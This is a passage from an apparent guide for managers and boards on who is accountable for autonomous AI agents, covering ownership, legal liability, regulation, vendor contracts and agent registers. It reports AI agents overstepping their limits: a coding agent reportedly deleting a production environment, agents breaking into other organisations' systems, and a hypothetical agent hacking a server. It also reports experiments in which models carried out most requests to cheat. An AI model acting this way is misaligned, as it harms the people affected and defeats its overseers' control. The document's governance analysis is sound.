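The PwC arrangement is harder to copy where an agent acts by itself. At PwC, a specialist reads every draft, so an agent's mistake does harm only if the specialist misses it. Most of the retailer's refunds go out before any employee has seen them, so the owner's choice of limits matters more. PwC's risk team also only advises, which may be too weak a check on an agent that can spend money. The case study describes how the firm allocated the duties but does not report any serious error that tested the allocation.

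### When the owner leaves

The refund agent keeps paying on the day its owner leaves, whether or not anyone has taken her place. A team of clerks in that position would soon ask who their new manager was. The retailer therefore needs a procedure that starts without anyone noticing a problem:

1. When the head of customer service resigns, the personnel department looks her up in the agent register and tells the chief operating officer which agents she owns.
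2. On her last day, the chief operating officer becomes the owner until someone else accepts the role.
3. The successor repeats the four tests, reads a week's sample of payments and refusals, and signs the purpose and limits again. She may well choose lower ones.
4. If nobody has signed after 30 days, the payment system lowers the action limit from 100 euros to 30. After 60 days it lowers the limit to zero.

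The deadlines are arbitrary, but the reduction is gradual because stopping the agent at once would send all its work to a department whose head has just left. Somebody would then probably find a way around the rule. The chief operating officer is also more likely to find a successor if the backlog will otherwise start to grow on a known date.

The agent should never run under its owner's login. If it does, closing her account when she leaves stops the refunds without warning. The technology department may keep the account open to avoid that, which leaves a working login for someone who no longer works there. IMDA advises giving each agent a unique identity.

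Promotions and reorganisations need the same procedure as resignations. They are easier to miss because the previous owner still works at the organisation and people keep sending her the reports.

### How accountability goes wrong

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses damage claims for three weeks because it can't interpret photographs taken in poor light. The engineers say that customer service wrote the policy on photographs, customer service says that the technology department chose the model, and the security team says that it tested only for attacks. They are all telling the truth, and each did their own part properly, but without an owner, nobody at the retailer was responsible for checking whether the whole system worked.

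Someone who had little control can also be held accountable. Suppose the agent makes payments of up to 60 euros on its own, and a junior employee approves the 300 payments a day that fall between 60 and 100 euros. In an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. She didn't choose the volume or write the policy, and she sees only the evidence the agent shows her. If a group of fraudsters gets 40 payments past her, the record will show that she approved them all.

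The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and its designers.

If the junior employee approved payments without opening the photographs when she had time to look, that was her failure. But the owner is accountable for giving her 96 seconds. Under PwC's division of duties, the use case owner would also be accountable for a failure caused by overloaded reviewers.

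#### The AWS outage of December 2025

A dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows that it matters a great deal how a company describes a cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said that a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The Financial Times reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

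Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said that the outage affected a single service for analysing cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

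The two accounts are compatible. Somebody's access was too broad, and an agent may have used it to do something drastic. Amazon is right that better access controls would have prevented the harm, as they would have in the Replit case. But "user error" describes only the final step in what went wrong. According to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon's statement doesn't identify who misconfigured them. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A manager with authority over the agent's use, unlike an individual engineer, could have introduced that rule before the outage.

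Jacobs also reports that Amazon had set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use AI coding tools at least once a week. A company that sets such a target should make the person responsible for meeting it also answerable for the permissions the tools receive. Otherwise a manager gets credit for adoption while an engineer gets blamed for an outage.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Amazon punished the engineer, and the company changed its controls, so this isn't a clear case of a moral crumple zone, though it could easily have become one.

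A later dispute at Amazon concerned who records the cause of an incident. After outages at its online shop in early 2026, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) wrote that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". It added that, according to CNBC, someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents.

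There may have been a good reason for the edit, since early drafts of incident reports are often wrong. But a board that receives only the final version can't tell whether an edit corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing, so internal audit should be able to read the drafts. On Amazon's own account, some of the responsibility lies with whoever let the wiki go out of date. Few companies would think to include that person in a table of duties for AI.

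### What people ask of a machine

An owner also has to set the agent's goal, and experiments suggest that this is when the owner most needs oversight. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported 13 experiments. In the basic task, each participant saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting a six each time earned 60.

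The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. They varied how people instructed the program.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose an honest, a partly inflated or a wholly dishonest set of data to train the program | About 50% |
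| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a further study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those given the choice did, and their results were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort with lying. A person who writes a rule that reports a two as a six has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

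The 15 percent figure depends on counting only people who set the dial fully to accuracy as honest, and someone who chose the middle may have thought it a reasonable compromise. Relabelling the ends of the dial didn't change the finding, which reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it. Full cheating also became more common when people delegated by examples or goals, so classification doesn't explain the whole effect.

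For a company, the doubt about intentions makes the result more worrying. A manager who tells an agent to minimise refund costs may not intend to cheat anyone. Suppose the head of customer service tells the agent to cut the daily refund cost of 80,000 euros by 10 percent. The agent can do this by refusing 200 claims of average size a day, perhaps by demanding photographs that customers can't supply. She hasn't told it to turn away 200 honest people, an instruction she would never have given a clerk.

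A clerk might also have objected to a dishonest instruction. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents, and 975 others acted as the human agents. By the instruction writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than humans. Human agents carried out between about 25 and 40 percent of the requests for full cheating in this die task and a similar task about declaring taxable income, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task.

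The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Developers have since released much newer models, so those percentages are not a reliable guide to an agent bought today. The findings about people are probably less out of date, but the stakes were only a few cents and the participants were Americans recruited online, not managers with targets to meet.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect in the die task, except with GPT-4. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own instruction, worked best. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be adding a sentence such as "never ask for evidence that the policy doesn't require" to every case. This would help, but the model may still not follow it.

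The owner should put as much as possible into rules. A rule such as "Refuse claims made more than 60 days after delivery" may be harsh, but a colleague can read it and object. The owner should also have to report wrongful refusals alongside refund costs, and her bonus shouldn't depend on the costs alone.

### Whether agents need new management

Managers disagree about whether all this calls for anything new. For *Agentic AI at Scale*, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG put this statement to their panel of AI experts: "Holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." Sixty-nine percent agreed and 25 percent disagreed. The organisers chose the panel, so these figures are weak evidence about managers in general, and the panellists' reasons are more useful.

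Jai Ganesh, chief product officer at Harman International, argued for the majority that traditional management systems rely on machines being predictable. A company therefore has to define which decisions an agent may make and when it must escalate. With human workers, companies leave much of this to judgement. Shelley McKinley, chief legal officer at GitHub, added that companies didn't design today's workflows for the speed and scale of AI.

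On the other side, Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, pointed out that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai said governance starts with naming one accountable human rather than with a framework, and suspected that calls for new models are often a way to avoid doing so.

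Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statement, which assumes that software can be held accountable. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF rejected that assumption. A panellist could disagree with the statement for that reason and still want plenty of new controls.

Shah is right that companies should name an accountable owner, but his examples undermine the contrast he draws between naming an owner and adopting a framework. He says companies already govern fast, complex and opaque systems such as nuclear power, algorithmic trading and aviation. All of these operate under detailed rules written for the technology, and an airline would not be allowed to fly just because it had named an accountable person.

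Dias's comparison with employees holds up better, but it weakens when we consider why delegating to employees works. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that an employee acts knowing that misuse of authority may damage her future. An agent has no such future at stake. It also lacks the clerk's ability to refuse, or at least refuses less dependably. A company can manage agents much as it manages staff only if it provides substitutes for these restraints.

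DeBardeleben accepts much of the minority's case, including that organisations rather than models should be liable. But he argues that liability matters mainly after the harm is done, unless a company turns it into controls before the agent acts. That seems right, and it means the retailer needs both a named owner and some practices it doesn't use for clerks.

### Who checks the people who configure the agent

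One such practice would be independent oversight of whoever sets an agent's goals and permissions. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that agents shift power within a company towards these people, and proposes auditing their authority specifically. He would also score the gap between who has authority on paper and who uses it in practice, and require business, technical and governance staff each to confirm the score separately. Shariff, an independent researcher, presents this as a research agenda and has not yet run his planned pilot. DeBardeleben reaches a related conclusion about agents themselves, that whatever process proposes an action shouldn't be its only approver and auditor.

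Three possible changes to the refund agent show what such oversight could catch:

- Near the end of a quarter, the owner adds "be stricter with damage claims" to the instructions. A reviewer from another department would probably ask what "stricter" means and why it is needed now.
- An engineer gives the agent a tool for changing customers' bank details, to save the clerks some work. A reviewer who compares the new permission with the agent's purpose would block it.
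- Somebody tidies the wording of the refund policy, and the agent begins refusing more claims. A reviewer would probably approve this change, because nothing in the text looks wrong. Only testing or a sample of refusals would reveal the problem.

The experiments by Köbis and colleagues offer some indirect support for having an outsider read the instructions. Independent raters judged that 40 percent of the instructions written in the die task asked for some cheating, compared with 25 percent by the writers' own account. The writers may have been too kind to themselves, or the raters too suspicious, but the raters still noticed things that the writers hadn't declared. An outsider would have learned much less from the position of a dial, and people were least honest when they used one. A reviewer should therefore send back any goal that consists only of a number to reach.

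The main argument against independent oversight is that it may spread accountability thinly again. If three departments approve every change, each can assume that the others checked it properly, and the owner can say that they all agreed. Oversight also slows repairs to the agent. The retailer can avoid most of this by giving one reviewer the power to block changes without making them a co-owner of the agent. The reviewer shouldn't report to the head of customer service or earn a bonus from lower refund costs. Someone in finance or compliance would do, or perhaps an outside accountant in a small company.

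The reviewer would have to approve new goals, new tools, wider permissions and higher limits. The owner could still lower a limit or stop the agent without asking anyone. If the agent needs four such approvals a month and each takes two hours, the reviewer spends one working day a month on them. The agent pays out about 29 million euros a year, and few retailers would let a manager write the rules for a budget of that size without review.

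## What the law expects of companies, directors and managers

A company's internal table of duties doesn't bind its customers, its shareholders or a regulator. The company may be liable to someone its AI agent has harmed. Its directors or managers may also be personally liable, but this is much rarer. For some industries and uses, regulators require certain controls before anything has gone wrong. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund on a 38-euro kettle, normally only the company's liability is at issue.

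The answers vary by country, and a ruling in one place is at most a hint about how a court elsewhere would decide.

### When the company is liable for what its agent does

Many of the refund agent's mistakes raise no new legal issue. Under EU consumer law, a seller is liable for faults that were present at delivery and appear within two years. If the agent wrongly rejects the claim for the cracked kettle, the retailer still owes the customer a remedy. If the agent overpays, the retailer loses its own money and nobody has a claim against it. Cases are harder when an agent promises or does something that nobody at the company decided on.

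#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling, from Canada, concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay. An employee of the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

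In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" because in effect it made the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's description of what the argument implied, although press accounts, such as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, attribute it to the airline.

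Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

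PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) overstates the ruling in concluding that it established companies' liability for whatever their AI systems say on their behalf. The tribunal handles claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The finding also rested on a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could try to defend itself.

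Air Canada also argued its case badly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether such terms could have protected it. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal academics that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

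The central reasoning is still persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the chatbot being unable to act. An agent that issues refunds is, if anything, more clearly part of the retailer's business than a chatbot that only describes them. If the agent tells a customer by email that a 38-euro refund will arrive by Friday, the retailer should expect to have to pay it.

#### Rulings on agents that act

By late 2026, courts had decided few cases about AI agents that take actions for users. The most important is a US federal appeal over Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon at the user's request. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and in November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal Computer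 Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. A lower court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, set the injunction aside. Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained that the federal statute punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and that this means a person. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

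The decision came at an early stage of the case and concerns only the meaning of "access" in two statutes. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a company might control such an agent so closely that the company itself gains access. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

By this reasoning, if the user of a tool is the one who gains access, a company that uses a purchased agent on a supplier's website may be responsible for what the agent does there, and the agent's vendor may not be. Smith was reluctant to expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability, but he did not decide what happens when an agent goes beyond what its user asked.

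US lawyers describe different ways a company could be liable for what its AI agent does. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* expects courts to borrow from the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. A customer who reasonably believes that an AI agent speaks for the company could hold the company to what the agent agreed. Courts may also treat a company as having approved an unauthorised act if it knowingly keeps the benefit. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, regards a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, a company can't claim that its agent acted independently. The firm adds that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can make a binding contract that no human has reviewed.

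Under these routes, accountability generally falls on the company and its people, as Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) also finds. Mondaq, however, calls the US position unsettled. In Australia, *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) says that organisations will generally be liable for what their AI systems do, even without explicit human instruction.

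A vendor can sometimes be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as an "agent" of the employers using its software. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* cites this as one of the first attempts to apply agency law to AI. The ruling doesn't mean that the employers would escape liability.

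#### Harm to strangers

If an agent harms someone who has no contract with the company, the usual claim is negligence. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports from a discussion in Washington that a US claimant generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a recognised injury. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the audience that lawyers would pursue their companies rather than the model.

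These elements fit AI agents imperfectly. The Business Times describes a May 2026 discussion paper by a working group that IMDA convened in Singapore. In one of the paper's examples, a personal assistant agent has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. The company that built the model has never heard of the server's owner, so it is hard to argue that the two were close enough for the company to owe the owner a duty of care.

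A deployer is usually in a weaker legal position than the model's developer, because it chose the agent's task and access. Claiming that nobody could have predicted the harm is also becoming a weaker defence. Lawyers quoted in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* said that if breaches by autonomous agents become more frequent, claimants will find it easier to argue that they were foreseeable. A company that now gives an agent write access to live data may struggle to call a deletion unforeseeable, because the Replit deletion was widely publicised.

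A lawsuit and a bill may soon clarify some of this in the United States. Dickinson Wright reports that a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer access law after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during 2026. Unlike the shopper who asked Perplexity's assistant to visit Amazon, no customer asked OpenAI's agents to break in, so OpenAI can't easily argue that a user was the one who gained access. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act that could make developers and deployers civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack something. It was still a bill in early November.

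### When directors and officers are personally exposed

A company can lose a case over its AI agent without any of its directors having to pay. In the United States, the most closely watched basis for holding directors personally liable is Delaware's duty of oversight. Many of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its law governs their directors wherever the companies operate.

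The duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision* summarises it as an obligation to set up an effective reporting system and monitor it, so that the board addresses "red flags" of misconduct. A claimant can therefore allege that the directors made no real effort to create such a system, or that they knowingly ignored its warnings.

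*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019, is a rare case in which the first kind of allegation survived. Three people died after Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, didn't regularly discuss food safety, and had no process requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results that never reached the directors. Blue Bell replied that it complied with food regulations and that its managers briefed the board on general operations. The court held that this wasn't enough for a risk so central to a company that sold only ice cream, and let the case proceed.

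In January 2023 the Court of Chancery extended directors' duty of oversight to officers, the senior executives who run a company. McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties* explains that McDonald's shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's global chief people officer until 2019, whose job included providing a safe and respectful workplace. They accused him of ignoring sexual harassment across the company and of taking part in it. An officer's duty is generally limited to his or her own area. LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief* describes the duty as a good-faith effort to set up information systems there, and to deal with red flags or report them upwards.

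If the retailer were a Delaware company, its chief operating officer would owe this duty for the refund agent. The head of customer service might owe it too, depending on whether she counts as an officer.

#### Why these claims usually fail

The McDonald's shareholders won their argument that officers have a duty of oversight, but they lost the case. In March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against the directors, which JD Supra attributes to a lack of adequate facts suggesting bad faith. Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023) reports that the same judge also dismissed the oversight claims against Fairhurst, the former executive, after allowing them to proceed in January.

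Claimants face three obstacles:

1. The claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. Shareholders who want to bring it must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of the directors couldn't decide that question impartially. This requirement ended the case against Fairhurst.
2. They have to plead specific facts before they get the usual access to the other side's evidence. They can request some company records beforehand, but a board that never discussed a subject leaves few records of it.
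3. They must show bad faith, meaning that the directors or officers knew they were neglecting their duty. Carelessness isn't enough, even if it was serious.

Most oversight claims that survive a motion to dismiss also involve a company that broke the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a major cyberattack, because the shareholders had shown neither that the company broke the law nor that its directors acted in bad faith.

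If the refund agent ran out of control for a day and overpaid by 54,000 euros, that would fall far short of meeting this test. The risk is more serious where people's safety or a company's survival depends on its agents, as it might at a hospital group whose agents order medicines. If the group's board had never asked for a report on those agents, the case would clearly resemble Blue Bell.

Directors can protect themselves with fairly little effort by putting agents on the agenda, requiring reports and recording how they responded to warnings. Meeting the Delaware standard therefore shouldn't give a board much comfort, because it mainly tests whether directors tried to oversee the agents, not whether they did it well.

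Australia sets a lower threshold for liability. Evans and colleagues state that directors' duties of care and diligence there apply directly to the use of AI agents, and the country's corporate regulator can bring a case for a lack of reasonable care without proving bad faith. Executives can also be sued over their own conduct. Dickinson Wright notes that Florida's attorney general has sued Sam Altman personally, along with OpenAI, over the safety of the company's products. That suit doesn't rest on an oversight duty to shareholders, and no court had ruled on its merits by early November 2026.

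### Senior managers in UK financial services

UK financial regulation comes closest to legally requiring an accountable owner. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and most other regulated firms must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), approve senior managers before they take up their roles.

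| | Delaware oversight duty | UK senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Directors and officers of Delaware companies | Approved senior managers of regulated financial firms |
| Who brings the case | Usually shareholders, on the company's behalf | The FCA or the PRA |
| What they must show | Bad faith | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and she didn't take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take |
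| What can follow | Damages paid to the company | A fine, public censure, or restrictions on working in the industry |

A UK regulator can penalise a manager without proving that she knew she was failing. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. In 2018 TSB had moved its customers to a new computer platform built by a supplier in the same corporate group, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its supplier properly. Although the case did not involve AI agents, a manager who accepts an agent vendor's assurances without checking them would run much the same risk.

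The FCA's conduct rules also require senior managers to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the delegation effectively. That rule was written with human deputies in mind, but a manager who let an AI agent approve loans would struggle to convince the FCA that software needs less oversight than a deputy.

The regime has no separate rules for AI agents. In July 2025 the government and the regulators proposed simplifying it, mainly by reducing approvals and paperwork, so firms should check the current text. The regime does not cover the retailer unless it also does regulated business such as consumer lending, but its chief operating officer could still use the statement of responsibilities as a model when he appoints the agent's owner.

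### What regulators require in advance

#### The EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems. They have to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in doing it;
- monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities about serious risks or incidents, and suspend its use if it presents such a risk;
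- keep the logs that it generates automatically, as far as they control them, for at least six months.

Wang (2026) notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that providers of these systems specify the oversight measures, while deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources to carry them out. That freedom has limits. Even if the junior employee with 96 seconds for each approval is competent and trained, an employer that gave her that workload would struggle to show that it had supported her oversight.

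These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and operating critical infrastructure, but not refunding customers for kettles. If the retailer let the same agent decide who may pay in instalments, or rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the new task could well be high-risk even though the software had hardly changed. A company that builds a high-risk system, or repurposes a general one for a high-risk use, can also take on the heavier duties of a provider.

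Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). High-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. A deployer of a recruitment agent should use the delay to make sure it can retrieve logs from its vendor, since it can't recreate them later.

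#### The US market access rule

US securities regulation has required controls on automated trading for much longer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's automatic controls must reject it if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits or appears to be a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't leave them to the customer whose software places the orders. The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a broker that lost hundreds of millions of dollars to faulty trading software in 2012.

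Every year, the broker's chief executive or an equivalent officer has to certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. The rule covers orders however they originate, so orders placed by a broker's AI agent are not exempt. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, tells firms to develop procedures for AI agents that may act beyond what the user intended, according to PYMNTS.

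No such rule applies to refunds, but the retailer could copy the certification with little effort. If the chief executive had to sign each year that the payment system blocks a refund of 101 euros, he would probably ask someone to try one first. Putting his own name on the document is useful because it leads him to ask such questions, but a signature doesn't prove that a control works, and an executive may sign whatever his staff put in front of him.

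#### Singapore's financial sector

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover AI agents. Boards and senior management would be responsible for overseeing AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and assess each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Riskier uses would need stricter controls, such as human oversight and testing.

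Guidelines of this kind aren't legislation, but MAS considers a firm's compliance with them when supervising it. The proposal would give institutions 12 months to comply after MAS issues the final version, so a bank in Singapore needs to check whether that period has begun.

### What a vendor contract can shift

A contract between the retailer and its vendor can decide which of them ultimately bears a loss, but it can't stop a customer or regulator who didn't sign it from pursuing the retailer. The contract therefore matters mainly after the retailer has paid and is trying to recover the money from the vendor.

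An AI supplier's standard terms usually let a company recover little when an agent makes a mistake. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern businesses' use of its Claude models, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where human review of outputs is appropriate. Anthropic provides the service "as is", with no warranty that outputs are accurate. It will defend customers against claims that their authorised, paid use infringes someone's intellectual property, but it makes no similar promise about an agent's mistakes. The terms exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and cap liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except under the two parties' promises to defend each other.

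Suppose the retailer pays 5 cents in model fees for each refund. At 2,000 refunds a day, that is 36,500 euros a year. A single day of uncontrolled refunds could cost 54,000 euros in overpayments, so even if the retailer won its claim against the vendor in full and recovered a year's fees, it would still be 17,500 euros short. It probably wouldn't recover that much, because a vendor that never promised accuracy hasn't obviously broken the contract when the model misjudges a photograph.

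These terms are typical. Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* found that every major enterprise AI provider disclaims accuracy and excludes consequential losses, and that providers commonly cap their liability at 12 months' fees. Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed large provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

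Companies that host software and data are adopting similar terms. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms June 2026* (2026) says that in its marketplace, the actions of third-party tools, AI-powered or not, bind the customer that enabled the tools. If a coding agent that a customer has enabled buys an expensive service there, the purchase binds the customer.

A large customer can often negotiate better terms than these. A higher cap on liability helps only after a loss, so the customer should consider what else to ask for. Evans and colleagues recommend audit rights, clear liability provisions and a duty to give notice of changes. The retailer's builders need that notice to handle model updates. IMDA suggests provisions on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and advises asking for technical features such as logs of every tool the agent uses. If a vendor won't provide those features,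 IMDA recommends considering another vendor, building the agent in-house or narrowing its task.

A small retailer has less bargaining power and may have to accept the standard terms. It can still keep the action limit and the total limit in its own payment system, where they apply whatever the vendor has promised. It may also be able to insure part of the risk. PYMNTS reports that since May 2025 Lloyd's of London has offered policies, through a startup called Armilla, that cover court claims from customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product. Such a policy may not cover the retailer's own overpayments, because customers who are refunded too much have no reason to sue.

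Wang argues that the organisation that bears the consequences of an agent's actions should have final authority over them. He is promoting his own method for recording and approving such actions, but the contracts support his point. A vendor that has capped its losses at a year's fees has much less reason than the retailer to care whether a particular refund is right, and it knows nothing about the customer. If a vendor insists on controlling an agent's permissions or withholds its logs, the owner should refuse to sign for that agent, because the retailer would be answerable for decisions it cannot limit or cannot examine.

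## What managers and boards need to see

The head of customer service can't answer for the refund agent unless she can find out what it does, and the board can't judge how well she manages it if she controls all the records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) set out the basic approach, which is to give agents identifiers, monitor them as they run and log their activity. IMDA now recommends all three, as do the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies.

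The retailer should first list its agents, then record what each one does, and then write reports, because reports can't cover an agent that nobody has listed.

### The agent register

Elsayed and Jones (2026) began *Agentic Explainability at Scale* by interviewing ten AI governance practitioners and experts at companies expanding their use of agents. Almost all agreed that the first step has to be an agent register, a central list of a company's agents. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. Some companies already had thousands of agents, many of them created by employees without technical training.

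Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in this finding. But the AI leader in Deloitte's interview, who had no clear inventory of the organisation's AI tools, had the same problem.

The refund agent's entry could fit on one screen:

- Status: live since March, next review in December
- Owner: head of customer service
- Reviewer of changes: a manager in finance
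- Purpose: decide refund claims under the written policy
- Risk tier: high
- Permissions: read orders, refund an existing order, mark it as refunded, email the customer
- Limits: 100 euros per refund, 90,000 euros a day
- Model and supplier, with version numbers
- Other agents and systems that it depends on

Elsayed and Jones propose a longer "agent card", which would also describe how the agent should behave and include evidence that it has no more access than it needs. They suggest that software should fill in the card automatically, which would keep version numbers and permissions current. But software can't verify whether the head of customer service still accepts the role of owner, so she should confirm that herself every quarter.

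PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) advises companies to list the AI inside purchased software and the AI tools employees use, as well as the AI they build. The retailer needs only one entry per product for tools that can't change anything, such as a writing assistant used by 500 employees, but every agent with operational authority needs its own entry.

### A separate identity for each agent

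An agent's identity is what it uses to sign in to other systems. IMDA sets four requirements for it:

- **Unique.** Each agent has its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. If the refund agent shared a login with a delivery agent, the payment system couldn't tell which of them had sent the money.
- **Accounted for.** The identity is tied to whoever is accountable for the agent, which for the refund agent is the head of customer service.
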